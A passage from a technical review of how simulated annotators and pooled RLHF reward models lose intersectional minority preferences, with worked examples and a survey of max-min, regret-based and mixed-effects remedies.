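The models' scores seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the overall average, but the "Black" profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Female raters scored comments only 0.003 above average, but the profile for women raised the models' scores by 0.039.

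The exact figure for Black women is less certain than the general pattern. The offensiveness dataset has about 250 raters, and roughly a quarter of them are not White, so only a few can be Black women. The published intervals reflect differences between models, so they would be narrow even if the result came from only a handful of raters.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, is more reassuring about models that receive no demographic prompt. It compared labels from three models with human labels in four datasets. The models' agreement with human raters differed by only a few percentage points between demographic groups, and depended much more on how much the raters disagreed with each other about the item. The models agreed slightly more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but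 more with non-White raters on a toxicity dataset. This suggests that the bias towards White raters that Occhipinti and colleagues found may be due partly to the data. However, Brown and colleagues merged all non-White raters into one group, so opposite results for Black and Asian raters could have cancelled out.

Demographic prompts also have unpredictable effects in more recent commercial models. Mehrotra and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's average error on offensiveness was 29 points with a plain prompt, 48 with a demographic profile and 5 with ten human-rated examples. The profile made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Even ten real ratings may be more useful in the prompt than a description of the rater.

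### Simulating opinion polls

Surveys are a broader test because they cover more people and subjects. In the Pew Research Center study *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, especially that of Black adults and Republicans. In a companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

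*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured this exaggeration by matching real respondents in European countries with simulated ones. The description given to the model explained about 19% of the variation in real people's answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Simulating 1,000 members of a group therefore adds much less information than answers from 1,000 real members would. It gives a precise estimate of what the model associates with the description, which may be far from what the group thinks.

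*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports the most direct test of intersectional groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared eight models with every group of at least 20 respondents in 15 Pew surveys, defining groups by up to three characteristics. To test whether a model used both race and party when simulating Black Republicans, for example, they recorded its errors for Black people and for Republicans separately. If it used both, its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of those two sets of errors.

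In 75% to 81% of cases, the errors looked more like those for one characteristic alone. Chance affects this comparison, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated the figure expected in two extreme cases. For GPT-4o-mini, it would be 40% if the model fully combined both characteristics and 84% if it used only one, and the actual figure was 78%. The models were barely better than chance at keeping the characteristic that mattered more, and they dropped race and religion most often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, did the same, although GPT-5.5's overall error was about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's.

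Real groups were much easier to predict. Rennard and Xypolopoulos predicted the answers of groups such as Black Republicans by starting with the whole population's answers and adding the amounts by which Black people and Republicans each differed from them. On average, 6% of a group's members would have had to change their answers to match this prediction, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's simulation.

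Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, improved simulations by generating several perspectives for each group and averaging the answers. Their error in predicting countries' opinion distributions was 8% to 26% lower than that of an earlier method built on models of broad communities. Using several perspectives instead of one cut the error for demographic subgroups by 30%, but it was still larger than the error for whole countries. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting by population, apparently because the model predicted larger groups less accurately. This result supports using equal weights for these predictions, but it doesn't show how much influence each group deserves.

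### Groups with no human data to check against

Researchers can test a simulation only where they have human answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos needed at least 20 respondents per group. Occhipinti and colleagues defined groups by at most two characteristics because narrower groups had too few raters. Wu and colleagues could check 79% of their subgroups, and the rest were in 17 countries without public survey records. They also use a language model to remove implausible combinations of characteristics before the simulation starts, and they warn that this step can exclude real minorities.

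Collecting enough data to check a simulation largely removes the need for it. Confirming a simulated percentage to within 10 points can take 96 members of the group, and their answers would give the developer an equally precise estimate from real people. With only five members, the developer could easily miss an error of 30 points.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that, after allowing for sampling error, the models were no less accurate for rare combinations such as Republican atheists than for common ones. The error for an untested group might therefore be of ordinary size, but the developer would not know its direction and so could not correct it.

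A few human ratings make it possible to correct simulated ones, but a weak simulation adds little information. A rank correlation of 0.23, as in DIVE, corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35 if scores are roughly bell-shaped. Combining a simulation that weak with 200 independent human ratings would be about as informative as having 230 human ratings alone.

If a group has no raters, adding up the separate effects of its characteristics, measured on real people, probably predicts its preferences better than simulating raters would. This estimate would still miss any preference specific to the combination, which only members of the group can reveal.

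## How a pooled reward model loses minority preferences

Even if a developer recruits enough people to measure a small group's preferences, a pooled reward model may leave those preferences out of the finished system. Fitting the reward model merges everyone's choices into one score, which obscures their disagreement. Tuning the language model on that score then makes it give the higher-scoring kind of response almost every time, even when the difference in scores is modest.

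### From a 63.5% majority to 99.6% of answers

Suppose 90% of raters choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.7, and the other 10%, who belong to one group, choose A with probability 0.05. Overall, A wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 63.5% of comparisons.

Training looks for the gap $g$ between the two scores that makes the average penalty as small as possible. With $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ as the model's predicted chance that a rater chooses A, the penalty is

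$$L(g) = -0.635 \,\ln \sigma(g) \;-\; 0.365 \,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(g) - 0.635$, so the penalty is smallest when the predicted chance equals the pooled rate:

$$\sigma(g) = 0.635 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \ln\frac{0.635}{0.365} \approx 0.55$$

Fitting a reward model to each group separately would give a gap of 0.85 in favour of A for the majority and 2.94 in favour of B for the minority, and the pooled gap matches neither.

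The minority still has some influence at this point, since the reward gap $g$ would be 0.85 without it. Tuning removes most of that influence. If the language model initially gives both answers equally often, the tuned model gives A $e^{g/\beta}$ times as often as B, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of A, whole crowd | Share of A, majority's ratings only |
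|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.98% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives members of the minority the answer they prefer about once in 255 times, although they would choose it 19 times out of 20. Even if they never chose A, the pooled rate would fall only to 63.0%, and the tuned model would still give A 99.5% of the time.

As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the tuning step would do this even if the reward model predicted the pooled choices perfectly. Without any penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough for the tuned model to give the majority's answer every time. The starting model also adds bias. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, the models often gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, perhaps because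 longer texts are less probable. If the starting model gives A 99 times as often as B, then even with $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives A 99.4% of the time. A starting model that favoured B would help the minority instead.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards variety, so that the model gives each answer as often as the pooled raters would choose it. In their tests, it reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for one language model and 41% for the other. In the example, the model would then give B 36.5% of the time. But the majority would get B as often as the minority, and varied answers would be a defect on a question of fact.

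### Why more data does not help

More comparisons from the same mix of people reduce sampling error, but they also make the minority's loss more certain. With 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for A's share runs from about 54% to 73%, and the tuned model could give A from 84% to almost 100% of the time. With more comparisons, that range narrows toward 99.6%.

Changing the mix of comparisons would change the pooled scores, which would favour B if the group supplied more than 31% of the comparisons. A developer who recruited the group at three times its share of the population, and did not reweight the ratings to match the population, would get nearly equal scores for A and B.

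### What the pooled score averages

If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores, one natural way to summarize their preferences is to average those scores, which gives what economists call mean utility. A pooled reward model instead averages the raters' probabilities of choosing each answer, then converts the result into a score gap.

The order matters because the logistic curve flattens out near 0 and 1. If a rater's gap in favour of B grows from 2.9 to 6.9, the rater goes from choosing A 5% of the time to 0.1% of the time. The preference has more than doubled in strength, but the rate that the rater contributes to the pooled average falls by only about five percentage points.

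*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this reverses the result. Ninety percent of a population prefer one answer by 0.5 points, and the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points lower than the alternative. The inoffensive answer has the higher mean utility, by 0.6 points, but the offensive one wins 56% of comparisons, so a pooled reward model scores it higher. If a model initially gives both answers equally often, tuning it on that reward with $\beta = 0.1$ would make it give the offensive one about 92% of the time.

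Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same distortion as a set of hidden weights. They prove that the pooled fit is a weighted average of the raters' preferences, for reward models that add up features of a text and under a simplifying assumption about how those features vary. Each rater's weight is the typical variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing the first answer. That variance is 0.21 for someone who chooses the first answer 70% of the time and 0.05 for someone who chooses it 5% of the time. Because the weight applies to all of a rater's preferences, raters with firm views on most questions also lose influence on the questions where their views are mild.

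Mean utility is not obviously the right target either. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so a rater who is deeply offended by an answer looks the same as one who is merely certain which answer is shorter. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of average as a social and political question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Mean utility also does not reliably protect small groups. In the example of A and B, it still favours A by 0.47, and tuning on it would produce A 99.1% of the time. The minority would need to make up 22% of the population for mean utility to favour B, compared with 31% for the pooled score.

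When there are more than two answers, the pooled ranking also depends on which answers the developer included. With unlimited data, it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. One group scores two answers 6 and 1, and the other scores them 3 and 9, so the second answer narrowly wins. If the developer adds a third answer, which both groups score 2 and neither likes best, the first answer moves ahead, with a Borda count of 0.62 against 0.55.

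The paper estimated scores for the options in 1,519 opinion-poll questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions and the top choice in 136. Whether a small group's preferred answer wins can therefore depend on how a developer sampled the answers, even if nobody's opinion changes.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

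A better formula cannot recover mean utility from the same data, because A wins 63.5% of comparisons in all three populations in the table.

| Population | Mean utility favours |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 63.5% of the time | A, by 0.55 |
| 90% choose A 70% of the time, 10% choose it 5% of the time | A, by 0.47 |
| 70% choose A 90.7% of the time, 30% choose it 0.1% of the time | B, by 0.48 |

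If the developer records only which answer won, the three datasets look identical. Shirali and colleagues prove the general result: without some information about who made each comparison, no method can reliably learn the ranking by mean utility, however much data it has. (*MaxMin-RLHF*, a paper on training for the worst-served group, has a related impossibility result.)

Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough for a partial correction. These pairs show how much preferences vary between people, and Shirali and colleagues use that variance to adjust the training formula. If every type of rater labels every comparison, they can recover mean utility exactly, but their method learns only from comparisons on which all the types agree. They prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly in this way must discard the comparisons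 on which the types disagree.

In a test with three artificial types, who liked long, short or medium-length texts, this raised a reward model's agreement with mean utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. It would be hard to use with many intersectional groups because they would rarely all agree. If 30 groups each independently chose A 70% of the time, all 30 would agree on about one comparison in 44,000.

### The Sign Estimator

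Developers can also avoid the impossibility by assuming something about how preferences vary. Ordinary training penalises a reward model according to the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Aouad and colleagues propose the Sign Estimator, which counts only whether the model gave the rater's choice the higher score. A developer can substitute it for the usual penalty without recording who the raters are.

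The guarantee behind it requires preferences to be symmetric around their mean, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Under that assumption, whichever of two answers wins most comparisons also has the higher mean utility. The ordinary pooled reward model can still rank answers wrongly, because it is fitted to the size of every majority as well as its direction.

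Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real American's answers to a long survey. The simulated people compared pairs of chatbot answers. The ordinary reward model disagreed with the panel's mean utility on 11.6% of pairs, and the Sign Estimator on 8.2%. The angle between the estimated and true directions of preference, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relation, was 63° for the ordinary model and about 41° for the Sign Estimator. The Sign Estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people. A 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method again predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method.

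These results concern the average of a whole population, and the symmetry assumption fails in the cases that matter most for small groups. A minority with strong views is far from the mean, with no matching group on the other side. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a population in which 70% mildly prefer an option and 30% strongly dislike it. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however strong the dislike is, so the Sign Estimator would choose it too, and it would also choose A over B in the example above.

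### Richer features and circular majorities

Sometimes a single score per answer cannot reproduce even the majority's choices. Suppose three equally large camps rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, for each pair, but the three gaps (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must add up to zero. The best the model can do is give all three answers the same score.

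Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect this problem in voting theory to how reward models represent text. A reward model computes each score from a list of numerical features, so two answers with the same features get the same score. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features too coarse to distinguish answers that people judge differently, and the agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single score can fit.

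If only members of a small group notice that a remark alludes to lynching, a reward model whose features miss the allusion cannot reflect their objection at all. Richer features can capture the allusion, but the model still has to give the remark one score for everybody.

In experiments with synthetic data and with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations, Dong and colleagues found that richer features lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A perfectly fitted model could ignore the extra detail, so adding features cannot raise its total error on the same data. The intermediate optimum therefore probably reflects limits on how well the scores were fitted. It is not a reason to prefer coarse features, which would only hide the disagreement.

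### An experiment with three groups of raters

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared a pooled reward model with separate ones in a small simulation. They programmed three groups of 20 artificial raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Gopinadh and colleagues then sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they had chosen, and fitted a simple reward model to each cluster. They did not tune a language model.

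| Accuracy | Pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best-served group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-served group | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The large rise in overall accuracy supports the basic point that one score cannot fit people who want opposite things. The experiment is much weaker evidence that majority preferences displace minority ones. The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but all three had 20 members. The pooled model's accuracy of 46.9% is also slightly worse than guessing, so it had learned almost nothing that carried over to new raters, rather than learning the majority's taste and losing the minorities'.

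The remaining 9.6-point gap could be due to chance. Gopinadh and colleagues tested on a quarter of the raters, which leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group. Even if the model served three groups of that size equally well, the gap between the best and worst results would typically be about nine points.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

With a finished reward model, researchers can check whose opinions its scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models. Elle gave each model a survey question with one possible answer at a time, recorded the scores, and converted them into percentages with the formula

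$$P(\text{answer } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

If a question has two answers and the model scores one 0.55 higher, its "opinion" is 63.5% for that answer and 36.5% for the other. Elle then measured how close these percentages were to each demographic group's answers, using 493 questions from American opinion polls and a second dataset of conversations with chatbots.

Overall closeness to people depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who named their party as "other" also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. Rankings of income groups were very similar across models, but rankings of ethnic groups were only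 weakly correlated (0.3), so the study does not show a consistent ethnic bias.

Elle's definition of a group allows for combinations of characteristics, but the published rankings cover only single-attribute groups. They cannot show whether a reward model fits a group such as older Black women worse than it fits older people, Black people and women separately. Telling reward models which group to answer for barely changed their scores, and most models matched a group better without such a prompt.

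The method may favour some groups for a reason unrelated to their opinions. A reward model whose scores are all close together produces nearly even percentages, which will best match the groups whose members are most evenly divided. The percentages also correspond to tuning with $\beta = 1$ from a model that gives every answer equal probability. A language model tuned with a lighter penalty (a smaller $\beta$) would express much more one-sided opinions than Elle measured.

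Pooling is only one possible cause of the pattern. A reward model inherits associations from the language model it is built on, and at least one of the seven, Starling, learned from AI feedback. The study dates from 2024, so newer reward models may rank the groups differently.

### When pooling is harmless

If all groups have the same preferences, pooling their comparisons is best. The Borda ranking then matches their shared ranking, and each group's data make the estimates for the other groups more precise.

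Pooling also does little harm when groups prefer the same answer to different degrees. If one group chooses A 70% of the time and another 95%, the pooled score fits neither exactly, but a model that nearly always gives A still gives both groups the answer they usually choose. Most items are probably like this, since even on Rastogi and colleagues' bias images, a panel from a different ethnic group would usually have reached the same verdict.

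Disagreement is also harmless when it is only noise. If every rater is inconsistent and chooses A 63.5% of the time, there is no minority preference to lose. Tuning still raises A's share of the model's answers to 99.6%, which makes them less varied, but A is the answer each person chooses more often.

A developer can tell noise from real disagreement by asking the same people twice. If every rater chooses A at random 63.5% of the time, a rater will give the same answer both times 54% of the time. With the example's 90% majority and 10% minority, the figure is 61%, and if each group always gives its own preferred answer, it is 100%. Detecting the difference between 54% and 61% would take more than 300 raters, and the second question would have to be a close variant of the first so that people did not repeat a remembered answer. Even then, the developer would learn only that some raters consistently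 disagree, and would need demographic data to find out whether they belong to a particular intersectional group.

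## Training for the worst-served group

Pooled training loses a small group's preferences because it minimises the average error over all comparisons, and a small group supplies few of them. Several methods instead minimise the error for the worst-served group. Even a small group can then affect the result, but the result also depends more on the groups with the least data.

### The max-min objective

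Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method in *MaxMin-RLHF*, after proving that a single reward model cannot fit groups with different preferences:

$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The left side is the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a model fitted to group $u$ alone. On the right, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the raters, $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and $D$ limits the size of the features used to compute the scores. In the earlier example of a 10% minority who rarely chose answer A, the pooled rate of 63.5% was 58.5 points from the minority's own rate of 5%, which is 90% of the distance between the two groups' rates. For a 1% minority, the gap would be 99% of that distance, so once a group is small, the error depends mostly on how unusual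 its preferences are.

Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximisation to find groups without knowing who the raters are. The method alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that gives their choices the highest combined probability and refitting each model to its assigned raters. Suppose that, on each of ten comparisons, one model gives an answer an 80% chance of being chosen and the other gives it 20%. If a rater chooses the answer favoured by the first model eight times, their choices are 4⁶, or about 4,000, times as probable under that model. A single comparison would give a ratio of only 4, so the method needs several choices from each rater.

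The last stage trains the language model on the group scores $r_u$, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the model to raise it.

In the first experiment, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A pooled reward model produced long, positive reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment. The minority was also fairly large, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that max-min training needs a minority share of roughly 20% to approach parity.

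A larger experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, raters mixed 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Pooled, raters mixed 1 to 1 | 55% | 53% |
| Max-min | 57% | 57% |

The max-min model learned its reward models from an even mix of raters, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row. Most of the second group's improvement over the top row therefore comes from balancing the raters. The remaining four points could be chance, since the test had only 50 prompts. Expectation-maximisation sorted all the raters correctly, but they came from two equally large groups. A real intersectional group with three members might be absorbed into a larger cluster.

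### Comparing losses or regrets

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the language model directly on comparisons. They assume that the developer knows each rater's group, and they include the group in the prompt. Their method minimises the largest group loss, where a group's loss is the average penalty for mispredicting its choices. During training, the method gives more weight to groups with large accumulated losses, and it corrects for group size so that it doesn't neglect groups whose comparisons are rare.

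Ramesh and colleagues tested training for the worst-served group on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the worst-served country's loss and narrowed the gap between countries. The two worst-served countries appear to be Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so the worst-served group need not be the smallest. The experiment treated each country's most common answer as its preference, which leaves out minorities within countries.

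Losses are hard to compare between groups because a divided group is harder to predict. In the example, a perfect model would have a loss of 0.61 on the majority, who choose A 70% of the time, and 0.20 on the minority, who choose A 5% of the time. If the model wrongly predicted that the minority chooses A 45% of the time, its loss on them would still be no higher than the majority's, so the rule would not correct the error. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem when one group has much noisier labels than the others.

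*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes training a shared model to minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average score it would get from a model trained for that group alone, minus the average score it gets from the shared model.

In the table, a group with 90% of the population and a group with 10% score three possible answers.

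| Answer | Large group | Small group | Population average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3 | 5 |

Answer A has the highest average score. The small group likes none of the answers much, so its score is always the lowest, and the max-min rule selects that group's favorite, C. Moving from B to C raises the small group's score by one point but lowers the large group's by four. The regret rule selects B, which leaves each group one point below its highest score.

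The max-min choice also depends on where each group's scale starts. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so they cannot show whether the small group's scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 6, 7 and 8. With 6, 7 and 8, the max-min rule would choose B, and with 11, 12 and 13 it would choose A. Regret is a difference between two scores from the same group, so the starting point cancels out. This is a strong reason to prefer regret when the scores come from separately fitted reward models.

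Chidambaram and colleagues tested their rule on simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Even the smallest group, the British, made up 15% of the raters. The largest regret was 1.73 under their rule, compared with 3.18 under ordinary training. In a second test, on simulated personalities, it was 3.44 compared with 4.14.

They also show that rater types can be impossible to discover if each person makes only one comparison, since two equally sized camps with opposite preferences look the same as a crowd of indifferent people. Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can reveal the difference. Suppose one camp scores the answers 2, 0 and −2, and the other scores them −2, 0 and 2. Then 12% of people would pick the answer scored 0, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent.

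### When groups overlap

These methods place each rater in one group, but a woman from ethnic group A belongs to at least three groups: women, group A, and women in group A. She can receive only one answer, so a developer cannot simply train a separate model for each group.

Good results for two overlapping groups do not guarantee a good result for the people in both. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men from group A, women from group A and women from group B. If a model serves everyone well except the women from group A, it serves half of all women and half of group A well. The same would be true if it served only the women from group A well. A developer who wants to protect an intersectional group therefore has to list it as a separate group.

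A broad group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so at least one intersectional group of women must have a true score no higher than that of women overall. If the list includes all the intersectional groups, the max-min rule therefore depends entirely on them, and they have the fewest raters. The same is true of regret.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a method for overlapping groups. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. Each comparison updates the mixes of all the rater's groups. The measure of success is distortion, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied to whole populations in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A group's distortion is the average benefit its members would get from the best single mix for that group, divided by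 the benefit they actually get. A value of 1 means the model does as well as that mix.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for every listed group at once, no single mix of answers would beat the model's answers within the group by more than

$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{n_k}} + \frac{8RH}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the expected number of raters from group $k$, and the margin is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. $R$ grows with the number of candidate answers, while $H$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Covering more groups therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, but each group still needs many raters. With two answers, 30 equally large groups and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible margin, only when each group has about 1,000 raters. A bound of 0.1 requires nearly 90,000 raters per group. Worst-case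 bounds are usually pessimistic, but this one provides no useful guarantee for a group of 20 raters.

A limit on distortion requires further assumptions. Each person must follow the Bradley–Terry model, with benefits on a common scale from 0 to 1 and the same degree of randomness in their choices. As data accumulate, the guaranteed distortion approaches

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}$$

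where $b$ measures how reliably choices follow benefits. At $b = 4$, someone picks the best possible answer over the worst 98% of the time, and the limit is 2.07. The group is then sure of only about half the benefit of its best mix. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this limit in the worst case. The guarantee gets much better when a group's members share a favourite answer, but people in the same demographic group often disagree.

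In the main experiment, 3,369 people rated four coffees, and the researchers simulated one comparison per person for the training data. With their method, the average distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups was 1.08. It was 1.28 with a method that learned one mix for everybody, which was worse than serving the four coffees equally often (1.12). The smallest group, people aged 45 and over, had 483 members, and every group except the group of all respondents had one defining characteristic. The experiment therefore supports the method for overlapping groups but does not test it on small intersectional ones.

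### Chasing the unluckiest group

When there are many small groups, one may score lowest only because of who happened to be sampled, as in the earlier example of 30 equally satisfied groups. Training can make this worse because it reuses the same data at every step. If five unusually critical people represent a group, the algorithm will keep adjusting the model to suit those five.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a related problem with image classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A model trained to perform well on its worst group classified at least 99.9% of every group's training photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of new photographs from the worst group. It had memorised the training photographs, and penalising large parameters raised its worst-group accuracy on new ones to 86.7%. In another dataset, even with such a penalty, accuracy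 on new images was 15.4 points lower than on training images for the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

The table shows how possible remedies would treat two groups when overall satisfaction is 70%. Two of five raters are satisfied in one group, and 50 of 100 in the other. The last row assumes that true satisfaction varies between groups with a standard deviation of 8 points.

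| Value compared | Group of 5 | Group of 100 | Group given priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 40% | 50% | 5 |
| Observed rate, at least 20 raters | Excluded | 50% | 100 |
| Lower end of 95% interval | 12% | 40% | 5 |
| Upper end of 95% interval | 77% | 60% | 100 |
| Partially pooled estimate | 66% | 55% | 100 |

If the true rate in both groups were 70%, a result at least this low would occur about once in six samples of five people and almost never in samples of 100. Giving priority to the larger group is therefore safer, but every rule that does so disadvantages the smaller one. A minimum group size excludes the smaller group however its members answer. Partial pooling includes it, but even if all five members were dissatisfied, the estimate would be 61% and the larger group would still come first. A rule based on the upper end of the interval is less strict, because the upper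 end would fall below 70% if at most one of the five were satisfied.

Using the lower end has the opposite effect, because greater uncertainty makes a group more likely to be prioritized. Sagawa and colleagues similarly propose adding an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's loss, where $n$ is the group's size. This protects small groups from neglect, but the model may fit a few individuals' tastes. A developer could use both ends of the interval, recruiting more people from a group when the lower end is low and changing the model when the upper end is low.

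### Whether a tiny group could decide for everyone

Critics can object that worst-group rules replace majority control with minority control. In the example with answers A and B, the majority's score gap is 0.85 in favour of A and the minority's is 2.94 in favour of B. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model minimises the largest regret by giving A, the answer nine people in ten prefer, 22% of the time. The result would be the same if the minority were one person in a thousand, because the rule does not depend on group size.

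Training for the worst-served group also gives raters a reason to exaggerate their preferences. If the minority chose B 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, A's share would fall to 11%. Whoever draws up the list of groups can also sway the result, since any faction on the list gets the same protection. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats resistance to strategic answers and limits on harm as alternative goals that a developer can build into training.

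One reply is that worst-group rules matter only where groups disagree, and they agree on most questions. A developer can also restrict such a rule to questions where a small group has much more at stake than others, such as whether a remark about its members is insulting. This is easier to defend than letting the group decide how long every answer should be.

Rules less extreme than max-min limit how much the other groups lose. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be "overly conservative" and offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance, but they leave open how to choose it. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that max-min is the extreme case of a family of rules, so a developer can choose a less extreme one. In the table of three answers, B is the best choice under a rule that maximises the geometric mean of the two groups' scores, and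 also under one that maximises the average while guaranteeing every group a score of at least 2. Both rules need scores with a meaningful zero, which comparisons do not supply.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) ties a group's influence to its share of the population and limits how much the group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Such a rule would stop a tiny group from dictating the outcome, but it would aim to give a 10% minority its preferred answer, B, only about 10% of the time.

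Brodkey and colleagues' method avoids much of the conflict by giving different users different answers. But it requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, and for an intersectional group that means knowing several sensitive facts about one person. It also cannot help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether a public platform should remove a post.

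## Reward models that share data between groups

When a rater compares two answers, anything that raises or lowers both scores by the same amount has no effect on the choice. If a strict rater scores every answer $u$ points lower than other people do, the strictness cancels:

$$(r_A - u) - (r_B - u) = r_A - r_B$$

A constant shared by a whole group cancels in the same way. The multilevel model for safety ratings had terms for ethnicity, gender and individual strictness, each of which moved all of a person's ratings up or down. These terms cancel in a Bradley–Terry model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical methods, notes that a characteristic such as a respondent's age can enter the model only if it interacts with the items being compared.

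Cancellation helps when groups differ mainly in how generously they score, because that difference cannot distort the comparisons. But it also hides whether a group likes either answer, which a developer may want to know. If a group finds both answers insulting, its members will still pick one, and the data will look the same as if they had liked both.

### Letting groups weigh features differently

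A reward model that shares data between groups must therefore let them differ in what they value. Suppose the model describes each answer by a list of features $\phi$, such as how direct, warm or long it is. A group's score for an answer is the sum of these features, each multiplied by the group's weight for it. A mixed-effects reward model builds the list of weights $\theta$ from four parts:

$$\theta_{\text{group}} = \theta_0 + a_{\text{ethnicity}} + b_{\text{gender}} + c_{\text{ethnicity, gender}}$$

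Here $\theta_0$ holds the weights for raters in general, and training pulls the other three terms towards zero. As in the multilevel model for ratings, only the interaction term relies entirely on the group's own comparisons.

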